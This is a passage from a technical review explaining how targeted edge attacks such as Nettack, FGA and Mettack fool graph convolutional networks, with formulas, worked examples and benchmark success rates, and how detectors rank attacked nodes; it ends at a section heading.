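# Targeted edge attacks on graph convolutional networks and the detection of attacked nodes

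## How a graph convolutional network labels a node, and what attacker and detector can do

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that sorts the nodes of a graph into classes, such as the papers of a citation network by topic. It computes each node's representation as a weighted average of the node's own features and those of its neighbours. An attacker can therefore change the label the network gives a chosen node by adding or removing a few edges around it, without changing the node's own features. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* as the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features. A defender has to work out from the graph alone which nodes have been attacked.

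### From words and citations to a label

Cora, a standard test graph, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper has 1,433 features, each showing whether the paper contains a particular word from a fixed vocabulary. The task is to sort the papers into seven topics, given the labels of only 20 papers per topic, or 140 in total (about 5% of the graph).

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the GCN for tasks of this kind. Their two-layer version is

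Z = softmax( Â σ( Â X W₁ ) W₂ )

X is the table of features, with a row for each paper and a column for each word. W₁ is a matrix of trained weights that condenses each row of 1,433 entries into 16 numbers. Multiplying by Â replaces each paper's 16 numbers with a weighted sum over the paper and its neighbours, and σ (ReLU) then sets every negative number to zero. The second layer takes the weighted sum with Â again, and a second trained matrix, W₂, turns the 16 numbers into seven scores, one per topic. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Row v of the result, Z, holds the seven topic probabilities of paper v, and the topic with the largest probability is the predicted label. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to raise the probability of the correct topic for the 140 labelled papers.

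The matrix Â represents the graph and is built from the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever a citation links two papers and a 0 elsewhere. Kipf and Welling add 1 to each diagonal entry, so that each paper counts as its own neighbour, and then divide the entry for papers u and v by √(d_u d_v), where d is a paper's number of links plus one.

This division determines how much influence a false edge has. If a paper and its two neighbours each have two links, all three enter the paper's average with weight 1/3. If an attacker then links the paper to an unrelated one that also had two links, the unrelated paper accounts for about 23% of the total weight. If the paper had started with fifty neighbours with two links each, the same false edge would account for less than 2%.

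A node's label can depend only on what lies within two steps of it. The inner Â summarises each paper's immediate neighbourhood, and the outer Â averages those summaries over the neighbours of v, so words reach v from its neighbours' neighbours but not from further away. In general, a label from a GCN with K layers depends on nodes up to K steps away. The two-step limit is easiest to see without σ, when the formula reduces to softmax(Â² X W), with a single weight matrix W, and row v of Â² has a zero for every node more than two steps from v. A new edge at a node two steps away still has a small effect on v, even if it leads out of the neighbourhood, because it changes that node's degree and therefore the weight with which its words reach v.

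### Homophily, and training on a single graph

Averaging over neighbours helps because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share labels and features is called homophily, and graphs without it are heterophilous. Earlier methods built homophily into the training objective by penalising different outputs for linked nodes. Kipf and Welling left the penalty out because an edge need not mean similarity, but their results show how much the network gains from the edges. On Cora, a network of the same form without Â classified 55.1% of test papers correctly, and the GCN classified 81.5% correctly. On two other citation networks, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 70.3% (Citeseer) and from 71.4% to 79.0% (Pubmed). *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports similar gains from averaging, from 0.53 to 0.71 with one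 layer and from 0.56 to 0.80 with two. On Cora, then, about a quarter of the test papers are labelled correctly because of the edges, which the attacker can change.

The way a GCN trains makes it more vulnerable. In most machine learning, the test examples arrive after training. A GCN instead trains on one fixed graph that already contains the unlabelled papers, with their words and links. This is called transductive learning, and it makes the distinction between evasion and poisoning attacks important. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) expresses both in one formula. The attacker picks a changed graph Ĝ that does the most damage to the predictions f(Ĝ; θ\*), where the weights θ\* minimise the training loss on a graph G′. If G′ is the clean graph, the attack is evasion, and the attacker changes only the graph that the trained model uses for prediction.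 If G′ is Ĝ, the attack is poisoning, and the model learns its weights from the changed graph.

Zügner and colleagues argue that evasion is unrealistic in the transductive setting, because the operator has to train the classifier on the current data, including any false edges. Poisoning is also harder for the attacker, because every candidate edge changes the weights as well as the average. It makes the defender's work harder too, since a classifier trained on a poisoned graph is less reliable for inspecting that graph. The two-step limit also no longer holds strictly, because a change anywhere can shift W₁ and W₂ a little. Evasion is still realistic when an operator trains a model once and then applies it to new nodes. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) points out that such uses are frequent in practice, although few of the node-level studies it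 surveyed covered them.

### What the attacker can do

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the predicted label of a chosen node, the target. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls. Every inserted or deleted edge must touch an attacker node. In a direct attack, the attacker changes the target's own edges. In an indirect attack, also called an influencer attack, the attacker leaves the target's edges unchanged and alters those of nearby nodes. A fraudster might do this after hijacking some accounts but not the target account. Indirect attacks are possible because the second layer carries changes at a neighbour through to the target. A whole-graph attack has no chosen targets and aims to lower accuracy over all nodes.

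The budget caps the number of changes an attacker can make. Zügner and colleagues set it to the target's degree plus two, because they had found that nodes with many links are harder to attack. A paper with three citations therefore has a budget of five changes, enough to outnumber its real neighbours. For attacks on the whole graph, experimenters usually set the budget as a share of all edges, often 5% or 10%.

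Attackers mostly insert edges rather than delete them. In *FocusedCleaner*, Zhu, Tong and colleagues (2022) gave Metattack, a common whole-graph attack, a budget of 10% of Cora's edges, and it made 495 insertions and 11 deletions. Jin and colleagues ran the same attack with the same percentage and counted 408 insertions and 98 deletions. They also found that most of the new edges joined papers with different labels and few words in common. Such an attack works by breaking homophily, and most detectors look for places where homophily is broken.

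Attackers can also alter features or inject new nodes, but detection studies usually focus on edge changes. An attacker does not need to know the classifier's weights. Nettack, the method of Zügner and colleagues, trains a simpler surrogate model and attacks that instead of the real one.

The classification margin measures how far an attack has got. For a node v with correct class c it is

margin(v) = Z(v, c) − max over c′ ≠ c of Z(v, c′),

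the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other. A paper with 0.7 on its true topic and 0.2 on the runner-up has a margin of 0.5, and below zero the network misclassifies it. Margins fall below zero on clean graphs as well: the GCN of Kipf and Welling mislabelled 18.5% of Cora's test papers with no attacker involved. A wrong label is thus weak evidence of an attack, even in the rare case where the defender knows the right one.

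### What the detector has to do

*Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the detection task. The detector receives a poisoned graph and the small set of known labels on which the classifier trains. It has no clean copy of the graph and no information about the attack or the edges it changed. It must rank the nodes by how suspicious they are. This definition assumes that an attack has occurred, which a real defender may not know. A detector can also rank the nodes of an untouched graph, in which case every node ranked near the top is a false alarm.

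Which nodes count as attacked depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, only the targets count, even if the attack is indirect and leaves their own edges intact. In a whole-graph attack, Xu and colleagues count every node whose neighbourhood the attacker changed. The rule for targeted attacks is awkward when the attacker links a target to an unrelated paper. That paper also gains a false neighbour, but it counts as normal, so flagging it is scored as an error.

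Detecting attacked nodes differs from two related tasks. One is finding the altered edges in order to recover the clean graph. The other is making the classifier robust, which requires only correct labels and need not identify anything. Zhu and colleagues show that accuracy can rise even when a method identifies the altered edges poorly. They ran GASOLINE, an existing method that edits a graph so that a GCN classifies it better, on a poisoned Cora graph. GASOLINE tended to insert more edges and removed none of the attacker's, and the GCN reached 62.3% accuracy. When they restricted the method to deletions, accuracy rose to 74.1%, but the overlap between the edges it deleted and the edges the attacker had altered (edges in both sets divided by edges in either) was still only 27.7%.

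Xu and colleagues see an advantage in detection because it leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas edge filters and robust models usually reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues' results on clean graphs only partly support this. On unattacked Cora, a plain GCN scored 83.1%. Deleting the edges between dissimilar papers beforehand lowered this to 82.4%, and replacing the adjacency matrix with a simplified approximation lowered it to 78.0%, but a robust variant that gives less weight to uncertain nodes scored 84.8%. Detection also has a drawback, because somebody has to act on the list of flagged nodes.

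### Scoring a detector

The defender sets a threshold on the ranking and flags every node above it. Recall is the share of attacked nodes that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal nodes that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate over all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked node ranks above a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Most detection studies report AUC, which is convenient because it does not require choosing a threshold.

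The AUC also doesn't account for how rare attacked nodes are. Xu and colleagues attack 40 targets per graph, and the part of Cora they use has 2,485 nodes. A detector with an AUC above 0.9 could have a recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 10%. It would then flag 36 of the 40 targets and about 245 normal nodes, so only about one in eight flagged nodes would be a target. For anyone who must check the flagged nodes by hand, the false-positive rate at a useful recall is more informative than the AUC.

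### The test graphs

Nearly all the evidence comes from five small graphs. Attack and detection studies usually keep only a graph's largest connected component, the largest set of nodes that can all reach one another along edges, so their version of Cora is smaller than the one Kipf and Welling used.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average links per node | Features per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 4.1 | 1,433 |
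| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | 2,879 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3.5 | 3,703 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 4.5 | 500 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | none |

The counts vary slightly between papers. Xu and colleagues list 5,029 edges for Cora and Jin and colleagues list 5,069, while Zügner and colleagues list 3,757 for Citeseer. These discrepancies hardly matter, but differences in targets, budgets and data splits matter more. Sun and colleagues warn that the variety of goals and data makes results from separate papers hard to compare.

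Four of the five are citation networks, with seven classes in Cora and Cora-ML, six in Citeseer and three in Pubmed. They are sparse. A typical paper has about four links, so two or three false edges make up a large part of what the GCN averages for that paper. Polblogs, a network of political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election, is far denser and has no node features. A GCN can still run on such a graph if the identity matrix replaces X, so that each node's only feature is its own identity. But a defence that compares the features of linked nodes has nothing to compare, so Jin and colleagues had to leave their similarity filter out of the Polblogs tests.

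## How a targeted attack chooses which edges to change

An attacker who is allowed to change five of the possible links to a paper in the Cora citation network has almost 800 trillion sets of five to choose from. No attack searches them all, and the main methods differ in how they narrow the search. A model with a single step of plain averaging shows which changes are useful to the attacker.

### A small example

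Suppose a graph has two classes. Every node of class A has the features (1, 0), and every node of class B has (0, 1). The classifier averages the features of a node and its neighbours, weighting each node equally, and uses the two resulting numbers as the scores for A and B.

The target belongs to class A and has two neighbours, both of class A. The average over the target and its neighbours is (1, 0), so its margin is 1. The attacker links the target to a B node. Three of the four nodes in the average are now A, so the scores are 0.75 and 0.25 and the margin falls to 0.5. A second B edge lowers the margin to 0.2, a third lowers it to 0, and a fourth changes the predicted label to B.

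| B edges added | Margin with two A neighbours | Margin with twenty A neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.14 | 0.68 |
| 22 | −0.76 | −0.02 |

A target with d neighbours of its own class has d + 1 nodes on its side, counting itself, so the attacker needs to insert d + 2 edges to outnumber them, or 22 for a target with twenty neighbours. This happens to equal the budget that Zügner and colleagues allow, which is the target's degree plus two. Each inserted edge has less effect than the one before it (0.5, then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.14), so the value of an edge depends on the edges already inserted.

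In a real GCN, the attacker's choice of B node also matters. Trained weights determine how much each word counts towards each topic, and the second layer brings in the new neighbour's own neighbours. The division by √(d_u d_v) gives more weight to partners with few links. If the target has two links and the attacker adds a third, a partner that previously had one link enters the average with weight 0.29, compared with 0.12 for a partner that previously had fifteen.

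### Nettack: scoring each edge on a linear model

Zügner and colleagues pose the attacker's task as a problem with two levels. At the outer level, the attacker looks for the changed graph G′, within the budget, that maximises

max over c ≠ c_old of ln Z\*(v, c) − ln Z\*(v, c_old),

where v is the target and c_old is its class before the attack. At the inner level, Z\* is the output of a GCN whose weights minimise the training loss on G′. An exact solution would therefore mean training a new network for every candidate graph. Edges make the problem harder still, because an edge is either present or absent and the attacker cannot approach the best graph in small steps.

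Nettack avoids the inner level by attacking the linear surrogate softmax(Â²XW). The attacker trains W once, on the clean graph, and then keeps it fixed. Softmax can go as well. It subtracts the same amount from the log-probability of every class, and that amount cancels when one class is compared with another. This leaves the surrogate loss

L(v) = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW](v, c) − [Â²XW](v, c_old),

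the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the old class. It is a classification margin with its sign reversed, measured on log-probabilities. Once it is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

Nettack then spends the budget one edge at a time:

1. List the pairs of nodes that the attacker may change. In a direct attack, every pair includes the target.
2. For each pair, insert the edge if it is missing or delete it if it is there, and compute the surrogate loss of the resulting graph.
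3. Discard the pairs whose change would fail a test on the graph's degrees.
4. Make the change with the highest loss permanent, and start again from the new graph.

For five changes on Cora, a greedy search computes about 12,400 scores instead of 800 trillion. However, it can miss a set of edges that work well together if none of them scores high individually. Nettack can also change words, and in each round it keeps the word or edge change that scores higher. In Zügner and colleagues' experiments, edge changes affected the surrogate loss more than word changes did.

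The search is fast because flipping one edge alters little of Â². The product XW doesn't depend on the edges, so Nettack computes it once and afterwards needs only the target's row of Â². The entry of that row for a node w is

[Â²](v, w) = 1/√(d_v d_w) × Σ_k a_vk a_kw / d_k,

where d is again a node's number of links plus one, and a_vk is 1 if v and k share an edge or are the same node. The sum runs over every node k through which features can travel from w to v in two steps, with staying put allowed as a step. If the attacker flips the edge between m and n, only the terms for k = m and k = n can change, along with the factor in front. Nettack subtracts the old values of those two terms, adds the new ones and rescales. The time this takes for one entry doesn't grow with the graph.

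The same formula shows why a direct attack affects the target more than an indirect one. Suppose every node involved has d = 4 after the change. If the attacker links w to the target itself, the terms for k = v and k = w both contribute, giving w a weight of 0.125 in the target's row. If the attacker links w to one of the target's neighbours instead, only one term contributes and the weight is 0.0625. Nettack scores edges the same way in direct and indirect attacks. For the indirect attacks, Zügner and colleagues picked five random neighbours of each target as attacker nodes.

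The search does not account for retraining, since it keeps W as it was on the clean graph. This shortcut was good enough, at least for direct attacks, in the poisoning tests of Zügner and colleagues. Those attacks changed the label of almost every target even after the GCN had trained on the altered graph.

### The degree test

Zügner and colleagues argue that a budget alone does not keep an attack unnoticeable, and they add a test on the graph's most prominent statistic, its degree distribution. In many real graphs the share of nodes with x links falls roughly as x^(−α), a power law, with many nodes of low degree and a few of very high degree. Nettack estimates the exponent from the n nodes whose degree is at least some minimum d_min:

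α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( d_i / (d_min − ½) ),

where d_i is here simply a node's number of links. It fits one exponent to the degrees of the original graph, one to those of the changed graph, and one to both lists pooled. With ℓ for the log-likelihood of a list under its own fit, the test statistic is

Λ = 2 × [ ℓ(original) + ℓ(changed) − ℓ(pooled) ].

Λ is zero when the two lists of degrees are identical, and it is larger the more two separate exponents improve the fit over a shared one. Nettack allows a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004. This check is fast because the fits depend on the degrees only through n and the sum of their logarithms, and changing one edge alters only two degrees.

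The threshold of 0.004 is very strict. A conventional test at the 5% level would call the lists different only above about 3.8. Two graphs drawn independently from the same power law would exceed 0.004, and so fail the test, in 95% of cases. Zügner and colleagues chose this threshold because they expect a suspicious inspector to worry more about missing a manipulation than about raising a false alarm.

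This strict constraint applies only to the list of degrees for the whole graph, which doesn't record which node has which degree or which nodes share an edge. In the small example, the target ends with six edges instead of two, and four of its six neighbours belong to the other class. Yet in a graph the size of Cora, these changes would alter only five of 2,485 degrees, four of them by one.

An attacker can reduce homophily while keeping Λ at exactly zero. For example, the attacker can delete an edge between two A nodes and an edge between two B nodes, then connect each A node to a different B node. This replaces two edges within classes with two edges between classes, but all four nodes keep their degrees, so the test detects no change.

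Nettack's second test, for word changes, allows a new word only if it often occurs together with the words a paper already has. Neither test compares a node with its new neighbours, so any mismatch between them stays in the graph, where a detector can look for it.

The degree test also does little to limit the attack. When Zügner and colleagues ran the attack without the test, Λ rose as they made more changes, so the test does exclude some edges. But the attack still pushed the surrogate loss above zero when they applied the test.

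### Following the gradient: FGA and IG-JSMA

Nettack computes the exact effect of each candidate edge, but on a simplified model. Gradient attacks make the opposite trade: they keep the GCN's own non-linear form and estimate the effect of each edge. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, introduced the best-known one, FGA. They train an ordinary two-layer GCN and define the target's loss as minus the log-probability of its correct class. They then treat each entry of the adjacency matrix as if it could take any value, and compute the slope of the loss with respect to it:

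g_ij = ∂L_t / ∂A_ij.

Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights. Here it gives every pair of nodes a score in one pass. A positive g_ij means that adding an edge between i and j would raise the loss, and a negative one means that deleting the edge would. FGA picks the pair with the largest absolute gradient, skipping pairs where the change is impossible (for example, adding an edge that already exists). It then makes the change and recomputes the gradients on the new graph. Chen and colleagues describe a direct version, an indirect version, and an unlimited version that may change any edge in the graph. *MGA* (2020) adds momentum, so gradients from earlier rounds also influence the choice.

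FGA has no degree test, and Chen and colleagues say this is why it runs faster than Nettack. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) timed both attacks in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*. On Cora, Nettack took 0.88 seconds per target and FGA took 0.10. The difference was relatively smaller on the much larger Pubmed, where Nettack took 31 seconds and FGA took 18.

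A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, but the attacker has to change an edge all the way from 0 to 1. In the small example, if the first B edge has a weight w between 0 and 1, the margin is (3 − w)/(3 + w), and its slope at w = 0 is −0.67. The slope predicts a fall of 0.67, but the margin actually falls by 0.5. Such an error doesn't matter if the ranking of the candidates stays the same, but that isn't guaranteed. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against actual changes in loss and found that they often disagreed, sometimes even in sign. These errors may still make little practical difference for a GCN, since Fang and colleagues measured nearly equal success rates for FGA and Nettack on Cora (90.3% and 90.4%).

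Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, tried to correct the error with integrated gradients, a technique first used to explain the outputs of image classifiers. They illustrate the problem with ReLU, the σ of the GCN. Between 0 and 1 its value rises by 1, but the gradient computed at 0 is 0. An integrated gradient averages the slope at many points along the way from one value to the other:

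score(i, j) ≈ (1/m) × Σ over k = 1 … m of ∂F/∂A_ij, taken k/m of the way along the path.

For the first B edge in the example, twenty such steps give a fall of 0.493, close to the true 0.5. The example varies only that edge, whereas Wu and colleagues describe a path for the whole adjacency matrix, with an all-zero matrix as the reference for scoring deletions and an all-one matrix for scoring insertions. Their scores therefore only approximate the effect of changing a single edge.

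IG-JSMA sets F to the GCN's score for the class it currently predicts and looks for the changes that would lower that score most. JSMA stands for Jacobian-based saliency map approach, an older attack on image classifiers. Unlike FGA, IG-JSMA scores the candidate changes once, sorts them, and works down the list until the budget runs out. This saves time but ignores how inserting one edge changes the value of inserting the next.

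To check the scores, Wu and colleagues removed each edge around one target node in turn and recorded how the model's prediction for that node changed. Most of the edges mattered very little. Plain gradients assigned some importance to nearly all of them, while integrated gradients with twenty steps came close to the measured effects. The comparison is a drawing of a single neighbourhood, so it illustrates the idea more than it proves it. Integrated gradients also improved the attack only modestly, because the same attack with plain gradients had already left only 4% of its targets on Cora correctly classified.

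| | Nettack | FGA | IG-JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | linear surrogate | two-layer GCN | two-layer GCN |
| Score of an edge | exact change in surrogate loss | slope of the target's loss | slope averaged along a path |
| New scores after each change | yes | yes | no |
| Check on degrees | power-law test | none | depends on the application |

### Whole-graph attacks: DICE and Mettack

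Two attacks without a chosen target appear throughout the detection studies. One is DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), which Chen and colleagues credit to Waniek and colleagues, who designed it to hide a community in a social network. It uses no model. At each step it randomly chooses whether to delete an edge within a class or insert one between classes, then picks the edge at random. This form requires the true label of every node, which is more than other attackers know. Chen and colleagues also use a targeted version, which deletes some of the target's links at random and connects the target to random nodes of other classes.

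*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presented Mettack (also written Metattack), which accounts for the retraining that Nettack leaves out. Mettack treats the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training starts. It trains a surrogate for 100 steps, then backpropagates the final loss through all of those steps to each entry of the adjacency matrix. The resulting meta-gradient estimates how changing an edge would affect the network after it had trained on the changed graph. Mettack reverses the gradient's sign for existing edges so that a high score always marks a useful flip. It then makes the highest-scoring flip that passes Nettack's degree test and retrains the surrogate from scratch before choosing the next one.

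The attacker wants to cause errors on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their labels. The strongest version of Mettack predicts those labels with the attacker's own model, then changes edges to maximise the loss on those predictions. With 5% of Cora-ML's edges changed, this version raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. DICE, which used all the true labels, raised it only to 18.0%.

Mettack lowers accuracy mainly by changing the weights the network learns. Zügner and Günnemann used it to change 25% of Cora-ML's edges. A network trained on the clean graph reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the poisoned graph, against 0.85 on the clean one. A network trained on the poisoned graph reached only 0.52, even when it made its predictions on the clean graph. Nettack's search holds the weights fixed, so an edge change can affect the target's prediction only by changing the features averaged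 for the target.

### Why attacks insert edges, and between which nodes

Wu and colleagues compared the edges chosen by Nettack, IG-JSMA and two plain gradient attacks. All four tended to add edges rather than remove them, and to connect the target to nodes with different words and labels. In Cora-ML, for example, the target node 200 had three links. Nettack deleted its edge to a paper with similar words and added edges to two papers that had no words in common with it. Wu and colleagues measure similarity with the Jaccard score, the number of words that two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. The deleted neighbour scored only 0.113, but the two new ones scored zero. Edge screening relies on such differences.

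Mettack has the same preference. Zügner and Günnemann sorted its changes on Cora-ML:

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Deletions | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About four in five of Mettack's changes were insertions, close to the share that Jin and colleagues counted on Cora. Most of the added edges connected nodes of different classes, while the deleted edges usually connected nodes of the same class.

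The small example helps explain the preference. While all the target's neighbours belong to class A, deleting one changes nothing, because the average of the rest is still (1, 0). The first B edge lowers the margin by half. Deleting an A neighbour helps the attacker only once the average includes B nodes. After three insertions the margin is 0, and deleting an A neighbour would lower it to −0.2, slightly further than a fourth insertion would. The attacker also has far more insertions to choose from. A Cora paper with four links has four possible deletions and 2,480 possible insertions.

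Changing an edge has a greater effect than changing a word because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a new neighbour shifts every feature in the target's average, while a changed word shifts only one.

Joining nodes of different classes isn't enough to explain a strong attack, however. Every edge DICE inserts does this, yet DICE does far less harm than Mettack. Zügner and Günnemann looked for structural properties that distinguished Mettack's inserted edges, including the earlier distance between the two nodes, the number of shortest paths running along the edge, and the number of links each node had. They found no clear separation, though Mettack tended slightly towards nodes with few links and pairs that had been further apart than average.

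*DeepInsight* (2021) gives a different account, in which both Nettack and Mettack link the target to low-degree nodes and increase the number of neighbours they share. The low degrees agree, at least in direction, with what Zügner and Günnemann measured. The shared neighbours fit less well, since two nodes with a common neighbour are only two steps apart.

### How much a single edge does

Fang and colleagues tried to put a number on the harm an inserted edge can do before any attack runs. Their "link noise" for an edge between the target u and a new neighbour v is

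LN(u, v) = DIS(u, v) / √( (n_u + 1)(n_v + 1) ),

where n is a node's number of neighbours before the attack, counting itself. The denominator is the familiar GCN weight after the insertion. DIS measures how much the network's predictions for the two nodes differ:

DIS(u, v) = −Σ_i h_u(i) ln h_v(i),

with h(i) for the predicted probability of class i. Take a target with probabilities 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. A new neighbour at 0.01 and 0.99 gives a DIS of about 4.1, while an undecided one at 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.88. The formula therefore ranks highest the nodes that have few links and that the network confidently assigns to another class. Fang and colleagues derive the role of degree and dissimilarity only for a one-layer GCN with idealised features, so for a real network the formula is a heuristic.

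Another experiment measured how much inserting edges lowered the GCN's probability of the correct class for one Cora paper, node 422. The GCN's weights stayed fixed, making this an evasion attack. The best single insertion lowered the probability by 0.32, the best pair by 0.45 and the best three by 0.47, so one edge achieved about two thirds of the drop that three could. The individual effects of the three edges in the best set sum to 0.96, about twice their combined effect. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the probability cannot fall below zero.

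The attacker also had many alternatives. The tenth-best single edge still lowered the probability by 0.25, and the ten best sets of three edges were almost equally effective, so blocking one edge would have done very little to protect this paper.

For node 422, the best pair of edges was the two best single edges, and the best set of three was the three best single edges, so a greedy search would have found both sets. This pattern does not hold for every target. Fang and colleagues flipped 75% of their Cora targets by inserting the edges with the most link noise. They flipped 94% when they used link noise only to make a shortlist and then chose edges greedily by their actual effect on a GCN, and 97% when they kept several promising sets during the search instead of only the best one. An edge's properties on the clean graph are therefore useful for making a shortlist, but the final choice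 has to take the other inserted edges into account.

The shortlist makes the search much cheaper. On Pubmed, the greedy version took 1.4 seconds per target, against Nettack's 31.

Almost none of the neighbours the attack chose belonged to the target's own class. On Cora, 31% came from the class that the network ranked second for the target, and 69% from other classes. This counts against the assumption behind SGA, an earlier attack that saves time by considering only nodes of the second-ranked class. The chosen neighbours also had few links. They averaged 1.66 links on Cora and 1.15 on Pubmed, compared with overall means of about four and 4.5.

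These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the shortlist was chosen by link noise, which already favours dissimilar, low-degree nodes. Nettack, the gradient attacks and Mettack provide independent support for the preference for dissimilar nodes, since none of them starts from such a list. The independent evidence for low degree is weaker, consisting of the slight tendency that Zügner and Günnemann found and the general description in *DeepInsight*. Fang and colleagues also tested only insertions, evasion attacks and homophilous graphs, and they warn that the results may not carry over to heterophilous graphs.

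## How often targeted attacks succeed, and on which nodes

In the first experiments with Nettack, the attack made a GCN misclassify almost every target. Later experiments found much lower success rates, largely because they let the attacker change fewer edges and included more targets with many edges.

### The early experiments

Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 nodes per graph, all of which their surrogate model had classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and twenty others chosen at random. For each target, Nettack could change both edges and words, up to a total of the target's degree plus two. After each attack, they retrained a GCN on the changed graph. The table gives the share of targets that the retrained GCN still labelled correctly.

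| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Simple gradient attack, direct | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random insertions | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, indirect | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The random attack linked the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. With this budget, the false neighbours outnumbered the real ones, yet about 60% of the targets in the two citation networks kept their correct label. Much of Nettack's success on those networks therefore comes from choosing the right nodes to link to the target. Indirect attacks were far weaker than direct ones, and on Polblogs they had very little effect.

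The attacks also worked on models quite unlike the surrogate. DeepWalk, an unsupervised method that ignores node features, correctly classified only 2% of the targeted Cora-ML nodes after the attack. Direct attacks still did serious damage when Nettack had access to only the 10% of Cora-ML closest to the target, whereas indirect attacks needed about 75% of the graph.

Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019) ran a similar test in *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*. They used the same graphs, the same budget and Nettack's original code, but allowed only edge changes. Their random attack spent half its budget deleting the target's edges and half linking it to nodes with other labels. On 40 Cora targets, the GCN's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 52.5% under random changes and to 16.0% under Nettack. The results on Citeseer were almost the same (87.5%, 50.0% and 15.5%).

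Nettack left 1% of the Cora targets correctly classified in one study and 16% in the other. Ruling out word changes may explain part of the gap, and so may differences in how the two teams trained their GCNs. Zhang and colleagues also found that Nettack did less damage to a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and to a Bayesian GCN, which treats the observed graph as one sample from a family of possible graphs. They suspected that Nettack's simple surrogate model limits how well its attacks transfer to other networks.

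### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo, Alom and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (May 2026) that differences of this kind make most published success rates impossible to compare. Studies often attack a model with fixed, untuned settings, use a single split of the data, or test a new attack under better conditions than its rivals. Their benchmark tests every attack with the same procedure on six graphs. It took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them to choose the models' settings.

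Nettack and FGA are two of the seven attacks. Four more come from the literature:

- PGD optimises fractional edge changes by gradient descent and then samples whole edges from the result.
- PR-BCD works in a similar way on random blocks of the adjacency matrix, so it can handle larger graphs.
- SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target.
- GOttack scores edges as Nettack does but considers only partners in certain structural positions.

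The seventh, L¹D-RND, is a deliberately naive baseline by Ngo and colleagues. It picks the target's new neighbours by their degree and features, without a surrogate model or gradients.

For each of five random splits of a graph, the procedure is as follows:

1. Try many settings for the model under attack and keep the one with the best accuracy on the validation nodes, using the clean graph.
2. Train that model and choose 50 test nodes that it labels correctly.
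3. Attack one target at a time with a budget of one to five changes, restoring the graph after each attack.
4. Check the target's label with the trained model (evasion), then retrain on the changed graph and check again (poisoning).

Repeating this three times per split gives 750 attacks per figure for the smaller graphs. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the model, and each attack uses the same type of surrogate regardless of which model it targets.

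The next table shows how often changing a single edge led to a wrong label on Cora. GNNGuard is a defence that reduces or removes the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes.

| Attack | GCN, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, evasion | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6% | 33.5% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 32.8% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 31.7% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
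| GOttack | 28.5% | 33.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 30.0% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 29.3% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2% | 15.5% | 6.3% | 6.9% |

One edge was enough to change the label of nearly a third of the GCN's targets. The six published attacks performed about equally well. Each figure is based on 750 attacks, so gaps of two or three points between them may be due to chance. The naive baseline succeeded about half as often. Against GNNGuard, however, all seven attacks did poorly, and the published ones did little or no better than the baseline.

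Retraining the GCN on the attacked graph did not lower Nettack's average success rate. With one edge, the rate rose from 27.8% in evasion to 32.5% in poisoning, averaged over four undefended models and three citation networks. The rate rose on Cora and Citeseer but fell by about one percentage point on Pubmed. The overall rise is somewhat surprising because Nettack chooses its edges without accounting for retraining. One possible reason is that ten of the 50 targets have the lowest margins, so a small change in the trained weights can make the model misclassify them.

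On Cora and Citeseer, models with tuned settings were generally easier to attack than models with fixed settings. For SGA's poisoning attacks on GIN, another graph neural network, the difference averaged about 15% across budgets. But on Pubmed, tuning sometimes made a model more robust.

### Larger budgets and other defences

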